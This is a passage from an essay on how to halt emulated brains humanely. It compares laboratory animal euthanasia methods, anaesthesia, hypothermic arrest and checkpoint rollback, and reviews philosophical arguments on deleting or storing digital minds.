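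Focused microwaves probably come closest to stopping a living brain everywhere at once. They heat the brain so fast that its enzymes stop working. Scientists first used them to preserve brain chemicals as they were in life. Estimates of the time to unconsciousness and death are 0.6 to 0.9 seconds for rats and 0.1 to 0.33 seconds for mice. Nobody has directly studied the animals' welfare, including how distressing they find the restraint beforehand. The equipment is also expensive and dangerous to its operators.

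| Method | Time to unconsciousness | What may distress the animal first | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decapitation | Disputed; about 3 to 17 seconds in rats | Restraint | High with a well-kept blade |
| Neck dislocation | Cortical responses fall within 5 to 10 seconds in mice | Restraint | Failed in about a fifth of mice in one study |
| Rising carbon dioxide | 156 seconds in rats, at 20% of the chamber per minute | Air hunger and fear | High |
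| Isoflurane | Mice can't right themselves after about 45 seconds | The gas itself, especially after earlier exposure | Animals can wake if staff switch to another method too soon |
| Injected pentobarbital | 104 to 140 seconds | Restraint and probably pain from the injection | High if staff inject it correctly |
| Microwaves | Under a second, by estimate | Restraint | Unknown |

No method in the table is best in every column. Pentobarbital takes far longer than decapitation, but the rat gradually loses consciousness without a major injury.

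### Current criteria and rules

The current American guidelines, AVMA (2020), list 14 criteria for judging a method of euthanasia. Those most relevant to an animal's suffering are how much pain and distress it feels before it loses consciousness, how long that takes, and how reliably the method works. Others include staff safety, the effect on people watching and disposal of the body. The guidelines treat injected barbiturates as acceptable for rodents. They accept carbon dioxide, decapitation, neck dislocation and microwaves only under certain conditions, such as proper training.

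European rules, by contrast, allow decapitation of rodents only if other methods are not possible, and they don't allow microwaves at all. They used to permit argon and nitrogen, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024) required member states to end the use of both gases for killing laboratory rodents from 4 December 2026. Farm animals are covered by different rules, and in 2026 the Commission authorised nitrogen-filled foam for killing some pigs outside slaughterhouses, according to pigua.info's *EU authorises new stunning and killing methods for pigs*.

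Regulators can't determine which method is most humane from an EEG alone. According to the AVMA guidelines, an animal must lose consciousness at some point between when it stops responding and when its EEG goes flat, but the EEG can't show exactly when. The guidelines also require staff to confirm that an animal is dead before disposing of it, because a heavily drugged animal can look dead and later recover.

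### Two kinds of electrical silence

Doctors can silence a patient's cortex with drugs and let it recover when the drugs wear off. On an EEG, this silence looks the same as that of a brain without oxygen. Charpier compares recordings from inside rat neurons in both conditions, which show that the cells are in very different states.

Half an hour after an injection of pentobarbital, the EEG was flat and the neurons received no spontaneous signals. But the neurons were still intact and charged, and they fired when researchers passed a small current into them. Their membrane resistance, a measure of how strongly a neuron's voltage changes in response to a current, was also normal.

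After a minute without oxygen, the membrane resistance had fallen, probably because the potassium channels that respond to low ATP had opened.

Drug-induced silence can therefore continue safely for as long as doctors maintain the drug and the blood supply, whereas a suffocating brain goes silent and then progresses to its discharge. If an emulation included membrane voltages and ATP levels, its operators could easily use them to tell the two kinds of silence apart. A checkpoint saved during simulated drug-induced silence should resume smoothly once the drug wears off, unlike one saved during an energy failure.

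Cooling can also silence a brain. It reduces the neurons' need for energy and delays their discharge, so surgeons can stop the blood flow for much longer than would be safe at body temperature. In *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, they anaesthetise the patient, cool the body to about 20 °C or below, and stop the circulation, for example to repair the main artery from the heart.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) describes a version of this operation that cools patients for up to an hour to 10 °C, at which neurons stop communicating altogether. Patients who wake up still have their memories and personalities, so these must survive without continuous brain activity. Hayworth proposes starting an emulation with the activity of a brain waking from such an operation, which could be simpler than reproducing the activity of an awake brain at one exact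 moment.

Hayworth's essay is an argument for brain preservation and doesn't cover how such an operation feels. The patients' recovery shows that a brain can restart after a complete stop, but not that the stop is painless, because they are already under anaesthesia when it happens.

### Patients whose circulation surgeons stopped

Ross and colleagues tested whether patients are aware of anything during circulatory arrest. They studied 36 people, whose lowest body temperature averaged 19.7 °C. They used equipment from the second AWARE study of cardiac arrest survivors to show each patient an image on a tablet and play the words "apple", "pear" and "banana" through headphones. The words began five minutes after blood flow stopped. Sensors on the forehead recorded an EEG and estimated how much oxygen was in the brain.

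The team interviewed 35 of the patients, typically six days after surgery. Nobody remembered the image or the words. When the team asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named the right ones. The researchers suggest that these patients may have learned the words without being aware of it, as some people do under ordinary anaesthesia.

The researchers acknowledge that chance could also explain this, since the three fruits are so common. The probability depends on how people choose. If each patient picked three different fruits at random from a list of six, there would be 20 possible sets, and at least three of 35 patients would pick the right one about 25% of the time. With a list of ten fruits, there would be 120 sets and the probability would fall to about 0.3%. But people don't choose at random, and apples and bananas come to mind easily. The researchers could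 have measured how often people name these three fruits by chance by asking the same question of patients who had heard other words or none, but they describe no such comparison group.

The timing is also a problem, because the tablet could repeat the words for up to 40 minutes, and a patient whose circulation restarted sooner might have heard some of them with blood flowing again. In seven of the operations, the tablet did not work properly.

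Three patients remembered other things. One recalled a conversation with God about whether to go to "the bad place or good place", but it is unclear when this memory formed. Another remembered being annoyed by Australian voices shouting, and a nurse trying to draw blood after the operation. The third was frightened by hearing someone repeat the same things, apparently without end. This patient also pointed to the area outside the intensive care room and said that the rooms kept changing, which sounds more like confusion after surgery than a memory of the operation.

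The EEG evidence is even more limited. Only nine recordings were usable, mostly because staff failed to transfer files. Eight of the nine patients already had a flat EEG in the five minutes before their blood flow stopped, and the other had theta waves. During the arrest, three of the eight previously flat recordings showed delta waves. All nine were flat in the five minutes after blood flow returned.

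Ross and colleagues regard the delta waves as a possible sign of some level of consciousness. But delta waves are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia, so they would be weak evidence even if they came from the brain. They also appeared only while the brain had no blood flow, which is strange because a loss of blood flow normally stops activity in the cortex, and I know of no reason for it to restart activity that had already stopped.

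 Slow movements of the sensors or interference from operating-room equipment could produce a similar trace.

The data can't connect the brain activity to the memories either. Of the three patients who named the right fruits, one had delta waves, but the other two had no usable EEG, and neither did the three patients with other memories. Ross and colleagues designed the study mainly to test whether such research was practical, and it gives little reason to think the patients were conscious while their blood flow was stopped.

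### Restoring activity in pigs' brains

In 2019 a team at Yale University led by the neuroscientist Nenad Sestan reported in *Nature* that it had restored some functions in pigs' brains four hours after death. The researchers took 32 brains from pigs killed for food and pumped a blood substitute through them for six hours. Blood vessels responded to drugs again, and cells resumed using oxygen and glucose.

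The fluid included a drug that stops neurons from firing, which can protect injured cells and also made the brains less likely to regain awareness. The team monitored the brains' electrical activity throughout and planned to use anaesthetic and cooling if any organised activity appeared, but none did. However, when the researchers cut slices from the brains and washed the fluid out, individual neurons could still fire. It is therefore unclear how far the drug, rather than damage, kept the whole brains silent.

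The Yale team treated the restart as the risky part. An emulation's operators would face a similar risk if they restored its simulated energy after a failure, because some regions might recover before others. They could copy the team's approach by blocking the simulated neurons from firing until all of them had recharged.

### Lessons for software

Operators can halt an emulation without catching it, holding it down, or using a blade, gas or injection. This removes most of what distresses laboratory animals before they lose consciousness. But an emulated mouse might still find the preparations unpleasant if operators always moved it to a particular simulated room before halting it, or disconnected its body first. Hawkins and colleagues recommend killing rodents in their home cages where possible, and the equivalent for an emulation would be to halt it in its usual surroundings, without warning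 signs.

Golledge's test could help operators check whether a method of halting has unpleasant effects. They could repeatedly halt and resume an emulated rat in one simulated chamber, leave it undisturbed in another, and then see which it preferred. A clean halt should make no difference, because the rat resumes in exactly the state in which it stopped and has nothing to remember. If the rat came to avoid the chamber where it was halted, something about the halt, the resumption or the preparations must have affected it. The operators would have to continue the same run each time, because going back to an earlier checkpoint would erase any bad memory the test could detect.

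The research on reliability applies almost unchanged to emulations. A halting procedure that works cleanly 99 times out of 100 but leaves half the brain running once might be worse than one that always works but takes a second longer. Operators should therefore test a procedure many times on models too simple to feel anything, and judge it by its worst results as well as its average. They should also confirm that every process has stopped, as vets confirm death, because an emulation that has stopped sending output may still be running.

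## Arguments about which ways of halting are more humane

An operator could stop an emulation by halting it at once, putting it under simulated anaesthesia and then halting it, slowing or dimming it gradually, or switching off its simulated energy supply and letting it die. If the emulation is damaged, the operator could instead leave it running and try to repair it.

The table compares these procedures, assuming that the emulation can feel and that each procedure works as intended. Slowing and dimming have separate rows because they affect an emulation very differently. The entries are inferences from the biology and engineering described earlier.

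| Procedure | Distress before the stop | Distress during it | What the emulation loses | What a restart inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate clean halt | None, unless it knows what is coming | None | Its future, if nobody resumes the run | An ordinary waking brain |
| Halt after anaesthesia or sleep | Perhaps fear or confusion as the drug takes effect | None | The same | A drugged or sleeping brain that has to wake |
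| Gradual slowing | None, if its surroundings slow too | None | The same | An ordinary waking brain |
| Gradual dimming | Confusion, possibly for a long time | Probably none by the end | The same, after first losing its abilities | A weakened brain, unless the operators reverse the changes |
| Simulated natural death | Perhaps suffocation and alarm | Probably none once the cortex is silent | The same | Discharged neurons and a recovery phase |
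| Repair while running | Whatever the damage causes | No stop | Nothing, if the repair works | A repaired brain that may remember the damage |

Simulating a natural death has few advantages over a clean halt. Researchers might do it to study dying, and an emulated person might want to die the way people always have. But the calm that some survivors of cardiac arrest describe may depend on chemicals the model lacks, and a person could say goodbye just as well before a clean halt.

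Repairing a running emulation is also hard to justify, because programmers, unlike surgeons, can pause the patient, change the stored numbers, and resume. They would need to keep the brain running only if the fault couldn't be seen while it was paused, and even then they could run it for a second at a time.

### Slowing the clock and weakening the parts

An emulation that is gradually slowed down doesn't feel sluggish, and its thoughts don't fade, so this way of ending it is less gentle than it sounds. If the operators start at real-time speed and halve the speed after every simulated second, the first 20 simulated seconds take about 12 days, and the 21st takes another 12. Inside the model, the 21st second is no different from the first, because the update rule doesn't contain clock time.

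A slowed emulation could notice the change only through something that kept its normal speed. An operator's voice through a microphone, for example, would sound twice as fast and an octave higher to an emulation running at half speed. Slowing gives the operators more clock time to deal with a fault, but a pause gives them as much as they like.

Dimming is different because it changes the states that the program computes. Suppose the operators multiply the strength of every synapse within each brain region by a number α, which they lower from 1 to 0. In a very simple model, a region's activity r is the sum of the input I from outside and the region's own feedback, which has strength w:

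r = I + αwr, so r = I / (1 − αw)

Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 weakens every synapse by 10%, but the effect on activity varies by region. In a region with strong feedback (w = 0.9), activity falls by 47%, from 10 times the input to about 5.3 times. In a region with weak feedback (w = 0.3), it falls by only 4%. An emulation might therefore lose track of where it was while it could still be afraid. Switching off neurons one at a time could be riskier, because losing too many inhibitory neurons early might start a seizure.

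*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her builders start with an average of thousands of people's brain scans and adjust it by trial and error. Before she can think coherently, she goes through a long phase that resembles dreaming or psychosis, probably with emotions and disjointed conscious thoughts. Bradley and Saad warn that neuroscience might not be able to tell whether a brain so far outside the normal human range is suffering. A healthy emulation that operators dimmed slowly could end up in the same kind of state.

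### Anaesthesia before a halt

The argument for simulated anaesthesia is that a halt might cause suffering without it. An emulated person might have to know about the halt in advance, if only to consent to it, and a sedative could make the wait less frightening. If the halt accidentally left part of the brain running, the person would presumably suffer less if already unconscious. Anaesthesia would also help if the last fraction of a second before a halt feels different because nothing follows it.

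It could also make a restart safer. If the saved state was incomplete, or the simulated body failed to connect, the operators would have some time to notice before the emulation woke.

The main argument against anaesthesia is that it requires a model of the drug, and the model may be wrong. Real anaesthetics act on particular receptors, but a spiking network doesn't represent drug concentrations. Its builders would have to imitate the drug's effect, for instance by strengthening every inhibitory synapse. If they strengthened the synapses too little, the emulation might be awake and confused. If the imitation mostly blocked commands to the muscles, the emulation might be fully awake but unable to show it, like a paralysed patient whose anaesthetic has failed.

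In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggests a simpler measure, "virtual painkillers" that leave out the signals corresponding to pain. These might work better than real painkillers, but they wouldn't remove fear or confusion, which are the more likely problems in a shutdown. Bradley and Saad add that disabling an emulation's pain system from the outset would probably impair how it functions. This impairment matters less if the operators disable the pain system only in the last moments.

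The choice can be written as a comparison of risks. Let p be the chance that a halt goes wrong and D the distress this would cause. Let s be the share of that distress that anaesthesia would prevent on average. Let q be the chance that the drug model goes wrong, E the distress this would cause, and c the ordinary discomfort of going under. Anaesthesia reduces the expected distress only if

psD > qE + c

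If the two kinds of failure are equally bad and going under is painless, this becomes q < ps. If a halt goes wrong once in 1,000 times and the drug prevents 90% of the resulting distress, the drug model would have to fail fewer than 9 times in 10,000, so it would have to be more reliable than the halt itself.

Improving the halt is usually better than adding a simulated drug, because engineers can use networks too simple to feel anything to test whether a halt is clean, while testing whether a drug removes consciousness requires an emulation that might be conscious. A drug might still be worthwhile for an emulated person who was terrified and asked for one.

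Natural sleep avoids much of this problem because it requires no untested drug model. A faithful emulation with a normal sleep cycle could fall asleep without drugs, so the operators could wait for deep sleep and then halt it. At ten times real-time speed, they would rarely have to wait more than a couple of hours. Sleep gives less protection than anaesthesia, because a fault could wake the sleeper. Some operators would also have a financial reason to keep their emulations from sleeping. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company that owns Emma finds sleep too costly and keeps returning her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap.

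### A mouse on a failing cluster

Suppose an emulated mouse runs on 1,000 machines, each holding 70,000 of its 70 million neurons, at ten times real-time speed. A cooling fault starts destroying one machine every minute. The last checkpoint was saved 30 simulated minutes before the first failure.

If one machine fails and the others wait for it, the emulated mouse is paused and the operators can take their time. They can't continue from that moment, because the state of the 70,000 neurons on the failed machine is lost. They can load the checkpoint on a healthy cluster, but the mouse loses 30 minutes of its life. Anaesthetising it first would make no sense, because they would have to restart the damaged brain to give it the drug.

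Now suppose the program carries on without the missing machines, and the operators notice two minutes after the first failure. By then, three machines have failed, 210,000 neurons (0.3% of the brain) are missing, and 20 simulated minutes have passed. The mouse may have noticed nothing if the builders scattered neighbouring neurons across the cluster, but it may have been terrified for much of that time if all three machines held neurons that restrain the brain's fear circuits.

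Halting the mouse at once is the best choice. A drug that took two simulated minutes to work would delay the halt by only 12 seconds of clock time, but nobody had calibrated it for the damaged brain. Slowing the run to a tenth of real-time speed would reduce the simulated time between failures from ten minutes to six seconds, but this would help only if the operators couldn't stop the run. Loading the lost neurons from the checkpoint into the running brain would mix states 50 minutes apart and might set off a burst of abnormal firing.

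The halt could still go wrong because the stop command may not reach every machine in a failing cluster. If a network switch broke, the cluster might divide into two groups that each treated the other as failed and kept running its part of the brain. Engineers call this fault a split brain. The built-in check for missing parts, suggested earlier for other faults, would stop both groups.

After the halt, the operators should check that nothing is still running, keep the damaged state for diagnosis, and resume the mouse from the checkpoint. The mouse will have lost 50 simulated minutes and will remember none of the damage.

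### What going back to a checkpoint leaves undone

If the damaged mouse was terrified, loading an older file doesn't change that. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a post on an online forum, assumes that inflicting pain is wrong even if the pain leaves no record and has no later consequences. Most people already accept this in medicine, where a drug that erased a patient's memory of surgery but did nothing for the pain wouldn't be an acceptable anaesthetic.

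Going back to the checkpoint spares the mouse any lasting fear, but it gives no relief to the run that suffered, which ended in distress. If the operators had instead repaired the damaged state and resumed from there, the frightened mouse would have felt its fear subside. That might be kinder when a full repair is possible and the memory of the fear would do little harm.

An emulated person might also want to keep the memory, to understand what had happened or to complain about it. In Emma's case, the company regularly erases her memory so she can't plan against it. Operators who roll a person back should at least keep a record of what happened and tell the person.

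Debugging could repeat the harm, because engineers often study a crash by making it happen again, and each rerun would compute the distressing states once more. The forum post describes a case in which someone saves every state of a painful simulation and later loads them into memory one after another. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this replay is not an emulation, because the program reads each state from a disk instead of computing it from the previous one. If that is right, engineers could examine the saved states of a crash without hurting anyone, so they should try this before rerunning the crash.

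### What a painless halt takes away

Suppose the operators have no spare cluster, so they halt the mouse cleanly and delete its files. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm anyone, because nobody is there to experience it. A clean halt is an unusually pure example of death in this sense, since it needn't involve a process of dying. Thomas Nagel and others reply that death harms us by depriving us of the good things we would otherwise have had. On this view, a painless halt can be a serious harm, and how serious depends on the life that would have followed.

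If the mouse had two good simulated years ahead of it, it would have lived them in 73 days of clock time. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is the right measure of what someone gains from a longer life. By that measure, the mouse loses two years, not 73 days. Some philosophers would give this loss less weight than the same loss for a person, because a mouse has few plans or memories that tie its present to its future.

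Shulman and Bostrom also expect that companies might often delete "obsolete" digital minds and immediately run newer ones on the same hardware. One emulation that lives for 100 years uses as much computing as 100 emulations that live for a year each, and the total happiness may be the same. But if death is bad in itself, as well as for what it prevents, running the 100 short-lived emulations is worse because it involves 100 deaths instead of one. It may also be unfair to minds that could have lived much longer.

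Bradley and Saad's argument about Emma covers ten kinds of wrong, including deception, confinement and the infliction of suffering. Wrongful destruction is the closest to halting. The company deletes many copies of Emma during her training, and Bradley and Saad regard at least some of these as distinct persons. Destroying a person usually wrongs them seriously unless there is a special justification, such as self-defence.

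Bradley and Saad reject the possible defence that the company deletes the copies to protect humanity, because the company destroyed many of them while they were too confused to threaten anyone, and it had created the danger by building Emma. They think the company's best defence is that its other mistreatment made Emma's continued existence worse than death. That defence admits the mistreatment, so the company can't use it to justify its conduct as a whole.

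They also don't think saving backups solves the problem. The company would have to decide when to save Emma, and every backup it ran would be another being it had created for its own purposes. It would also need a plan to ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. These objections are strongest for backups that someone intends to run as extra copies. A single checkpoint that replaces a crashed run, like the mouse's, doesn't add to the number of emulations, but someone still has to decide what eventually happens to it.

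Builders might try to avoid wronging an emulation by making it welcome its own shutdown. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft from a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, which is designed to find joy in plunging into the Sun. They doubt that creating even Sun Probe would be acceptable. Emma's values come from human brains, so the company would have to train her to want her own end. Bradley and Saad would count that training as brainwashing, so consent to a halt means little if the operators have engineered it.

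### Whether deleting a copy is killing

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and physics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He considers such destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create, and the harder it is to replace. He therefore argues that deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder. If other copies exist, he regards deletion as at worst like damaging property, because someone can restore the deleted copy from a backup.

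This rule doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious, which Aaronson sees as its great advantage. A court could apply it without first settling what consciousness is. By contrast, *Replication Ethics* (2017), which considers how much moral weight to give to several emulations of one brain, assumes that unconscious emulations have none.

The rule is also a limited guide to halting. It concerns destruction, so an operator can't use it to judge whether a shutdown hurts. It gives little protection to a laboratory mouse whose knowledge is neither rare nor hard to replace. And copies stop being identical once they run separately, so deleting one after an hour destroys an hour of unique experience, while deleting one after ten years destroys something much closer to a whole person. Aaronson's reasoning suggests that the wrong grows as the copies diverge, with no sharp line between property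 damage and murder.

Someone who accepts the deprivation view might object to deleting even a recent copy. The copy would lose the experiences it was about to have, and the survival of its twin may not make up for that. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether the two are the same person, which philosophers have not settled. They even disagree about whether two runs that stay exactly identical have two streams of experience or one.

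### Damaged emulations and indefinite storage

Sandberg became interested in these questions after turning off a computer and realising that this had deleted a neural network. The network was simpler than the chemistry of bacteria, so there was little to mourn, but a complex enough one might be worth caring about. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation that is destroyed but restored from a backup without its latest memories undergoes a "partial death", which seems less bad.

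It is unclear whether an emulated person with a backup may volunteer for a lethal experiment. Current standards for self-experimentation rule out some activities even if the volunteer wants to do them, although Sandberg notes that views about acceptable risk have changed over time. A backup reduces what the volunteer loses by dying, but it does not spare the copy in a painful experiment from the pain.

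The hardest cases involve emulations that are brain-damaged from the start, which flawed early scans may produce. Their makers would have a duty to look after them. According to the 2014 paper, as quoted by BioEdge, if we may not pull the plug on a comparable human, "we are forbidden from doing the same to the emulation." Sandberg foresees a large number of emulation "patients" that use up resources, do nothing to improve the technology, and have no realistic chance of a cure.

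Turning off a patient's ventilator is a poor comparison for halting an emulation and keeping its state, because the first usually kills the patient and the second does not kill the emulation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make the general point that it isn't always appropriate simply to apply current human norms to digital minds. A clean halt would end a damaged emulation's distress at once, and storing the file costs far less than running the emulation. If someone later found a cure, they could apply it before the emulation felt anything more.

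Sandberg is unsure whether it is ethical for makers to store damaged emulations while they try to build a better version. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he adds that some emulations might have rights but live lives "not worth experiencing", or be unable to say what they want. Storage could let their makers put off a difficult decision forever.

From the inside, an endless pause is exactly like death, because neither contains any further states. The difference is that a pause can end. If r is the chance that someone will eventually resume the emulation in good condition, and V is the value of the life it would then have, the expected loss from a pause is

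(1 − r)V

If a pause is certain to end well, the emulation loses only what it misses in the outside world, but a pause that never ends is as bad for it as deletion. An indefinite pause without a plan for restarting can easily lead to a death that nobody chose. If the file has a 2% chance each year of becoming unusable, for instance because its owner goes bankrupt, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100.

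In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) imagines a human version of this choice. A patient has the same incurable disease that slowly destroyed her mother's brain. Her doctors offer to end her life by pumping a chemical fixative through her blood vessels, and then to store her brain at low temperature. This appeals to her because the alternatives are ordinary euthanasia and a long decline. Her chance of revival depends on technology that doesn't exist, whereas a stored emulation needs only a working computer and someone willing to run it.

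Even a successful restart can be unkind, because a person who wakes after 50 years may find that everyone they loved has died. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time, which would at least limit how much the world changed between wakings. An emulated mouse would have less to miss, particularly if the operators saved its surroundings and companions too.

### Who may press the switch

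A stored emulation can't object, escape or ask for help. Chomanski (2022) discusses this kind of dependence in *Sims and Vulnerability*. Someone is extremely vulnerable to another person if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from that person, who is free to withhold it. Emulations fit this description because anyone with access to their hardware can change or erase them. Small children are similarly dependent, but they grow out of it.

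Chomanski uses a thought experiment to test whether it can be right to create such a being. A genie offers Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a healthy child. The genie will also implant a device that can change the child's personality and moods or kill the child instantly, and Balthasar will control it for life. He may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy hurting each other. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can reliably keep him from abusing the device.

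Existing institutions don't inspire much confidence. Chomanski cites studies that found no benefit to children's wellbeing from mandatory reporting of abuse or from investigations by child protective services, and notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. Chomanski would prefer human-like emulations to earn money and choose between competing protection agencies, so they could leave one that served them badly. Animal emulations couldn't do this, but the law could let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The prospect of damages might tempt some people to hope for abuse, but Chomanski thinks liability insurers could help limit this problem.

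An emulation can't earn money or change agencies while it is switched off, so any market protection would have to be arranged in advance. This could perhaps be done through a fund that paid for storage and for a guardian who could demand a restart.

Someone should be able to stop an emulation in agony immediately, without a committee's approval, but the same power lets a careless or hostile operator end its life. One solution is to let many people pause an emulation, with an independent review soon afterwards, but to require approval from several people with no financial stake in the decision before anyone could delete its last copy.

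### Where concern for suffering and concern for life disagree

In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, the philosopher Metzinger proposes that we should not create conscious suffering in artificial systems, or even risk it, "unless we have good reasons to do so." He asks readers to imagine a grant application to breed infants with mental disabilities for research. Any ethics committee would reject it, but the first conscious machines would probably be in a similar position to those infants, with poor senses, faulty control of their bodies, and negative emotions that their makers might not recognise.

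The principle comes from what Metzinger calls moderate negative utilitarianism, the idea that we should try to minimise total suffering. Metzinger argues that people agree more readily about which experiences are bad than about which are best, but doesn't defend a full moral theory. A state counts as bad if the being in it would prefer not to live through it. Metzinger suggests that happiness can't make up for some kinds of suffering.

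The principle concerns creating suffering, but it is also relevant to halting because each restart creates new experience. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would halt a possibly distressed emulation quickly and restart it only with a good reason. They might also prefer deletion to storage, since anyone who obtained the file could run it later for any purpose. Someone who gives more weight to continued life would want strong evidence of lasting misery before deleting the emulation, and would feel obliged to try to repair it.

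Both sides face a serious objection. If only suffering counted, it would be right to painlessly end any life that contained some, however happy it was otherwise, and almost nobody accepts that. Metzinger's "moderate" version may avoid this conclusion, but only by giving some weight to things other than suffering. A strict duty to preserve life, on the other hand, could require keeping a damaged emulation running through years of misery that no one could relieve, and an emulation that doesn't age might suffer for far longer than any human patient.

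A reversible pause removes much of the practical disagreement. When an emulation seems to be in distress and nobody knows how to help, both sides can support halting it and keeping the file, because this stops the suffering without yet giving up the life. They are more likely to disagree about the restart. Suppose a repaired emulation has a 90% chance of a good life and a 10% chance of severe pain that it can't report. Someone who values life may think the risk worth taking, while someone who thinks happiness can't compensate for such pain may refuse it.

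The operators could reduce that risk by resuming the emulation for a few simulated seconds at a time and checking for brain activity linked to pain. To recognize that activity, they would need recordings of the same brain in both good and bad states. If the emulation had been damaged from the start, they would have no recording of a good state, and the case for leaving it paused would be stronger.
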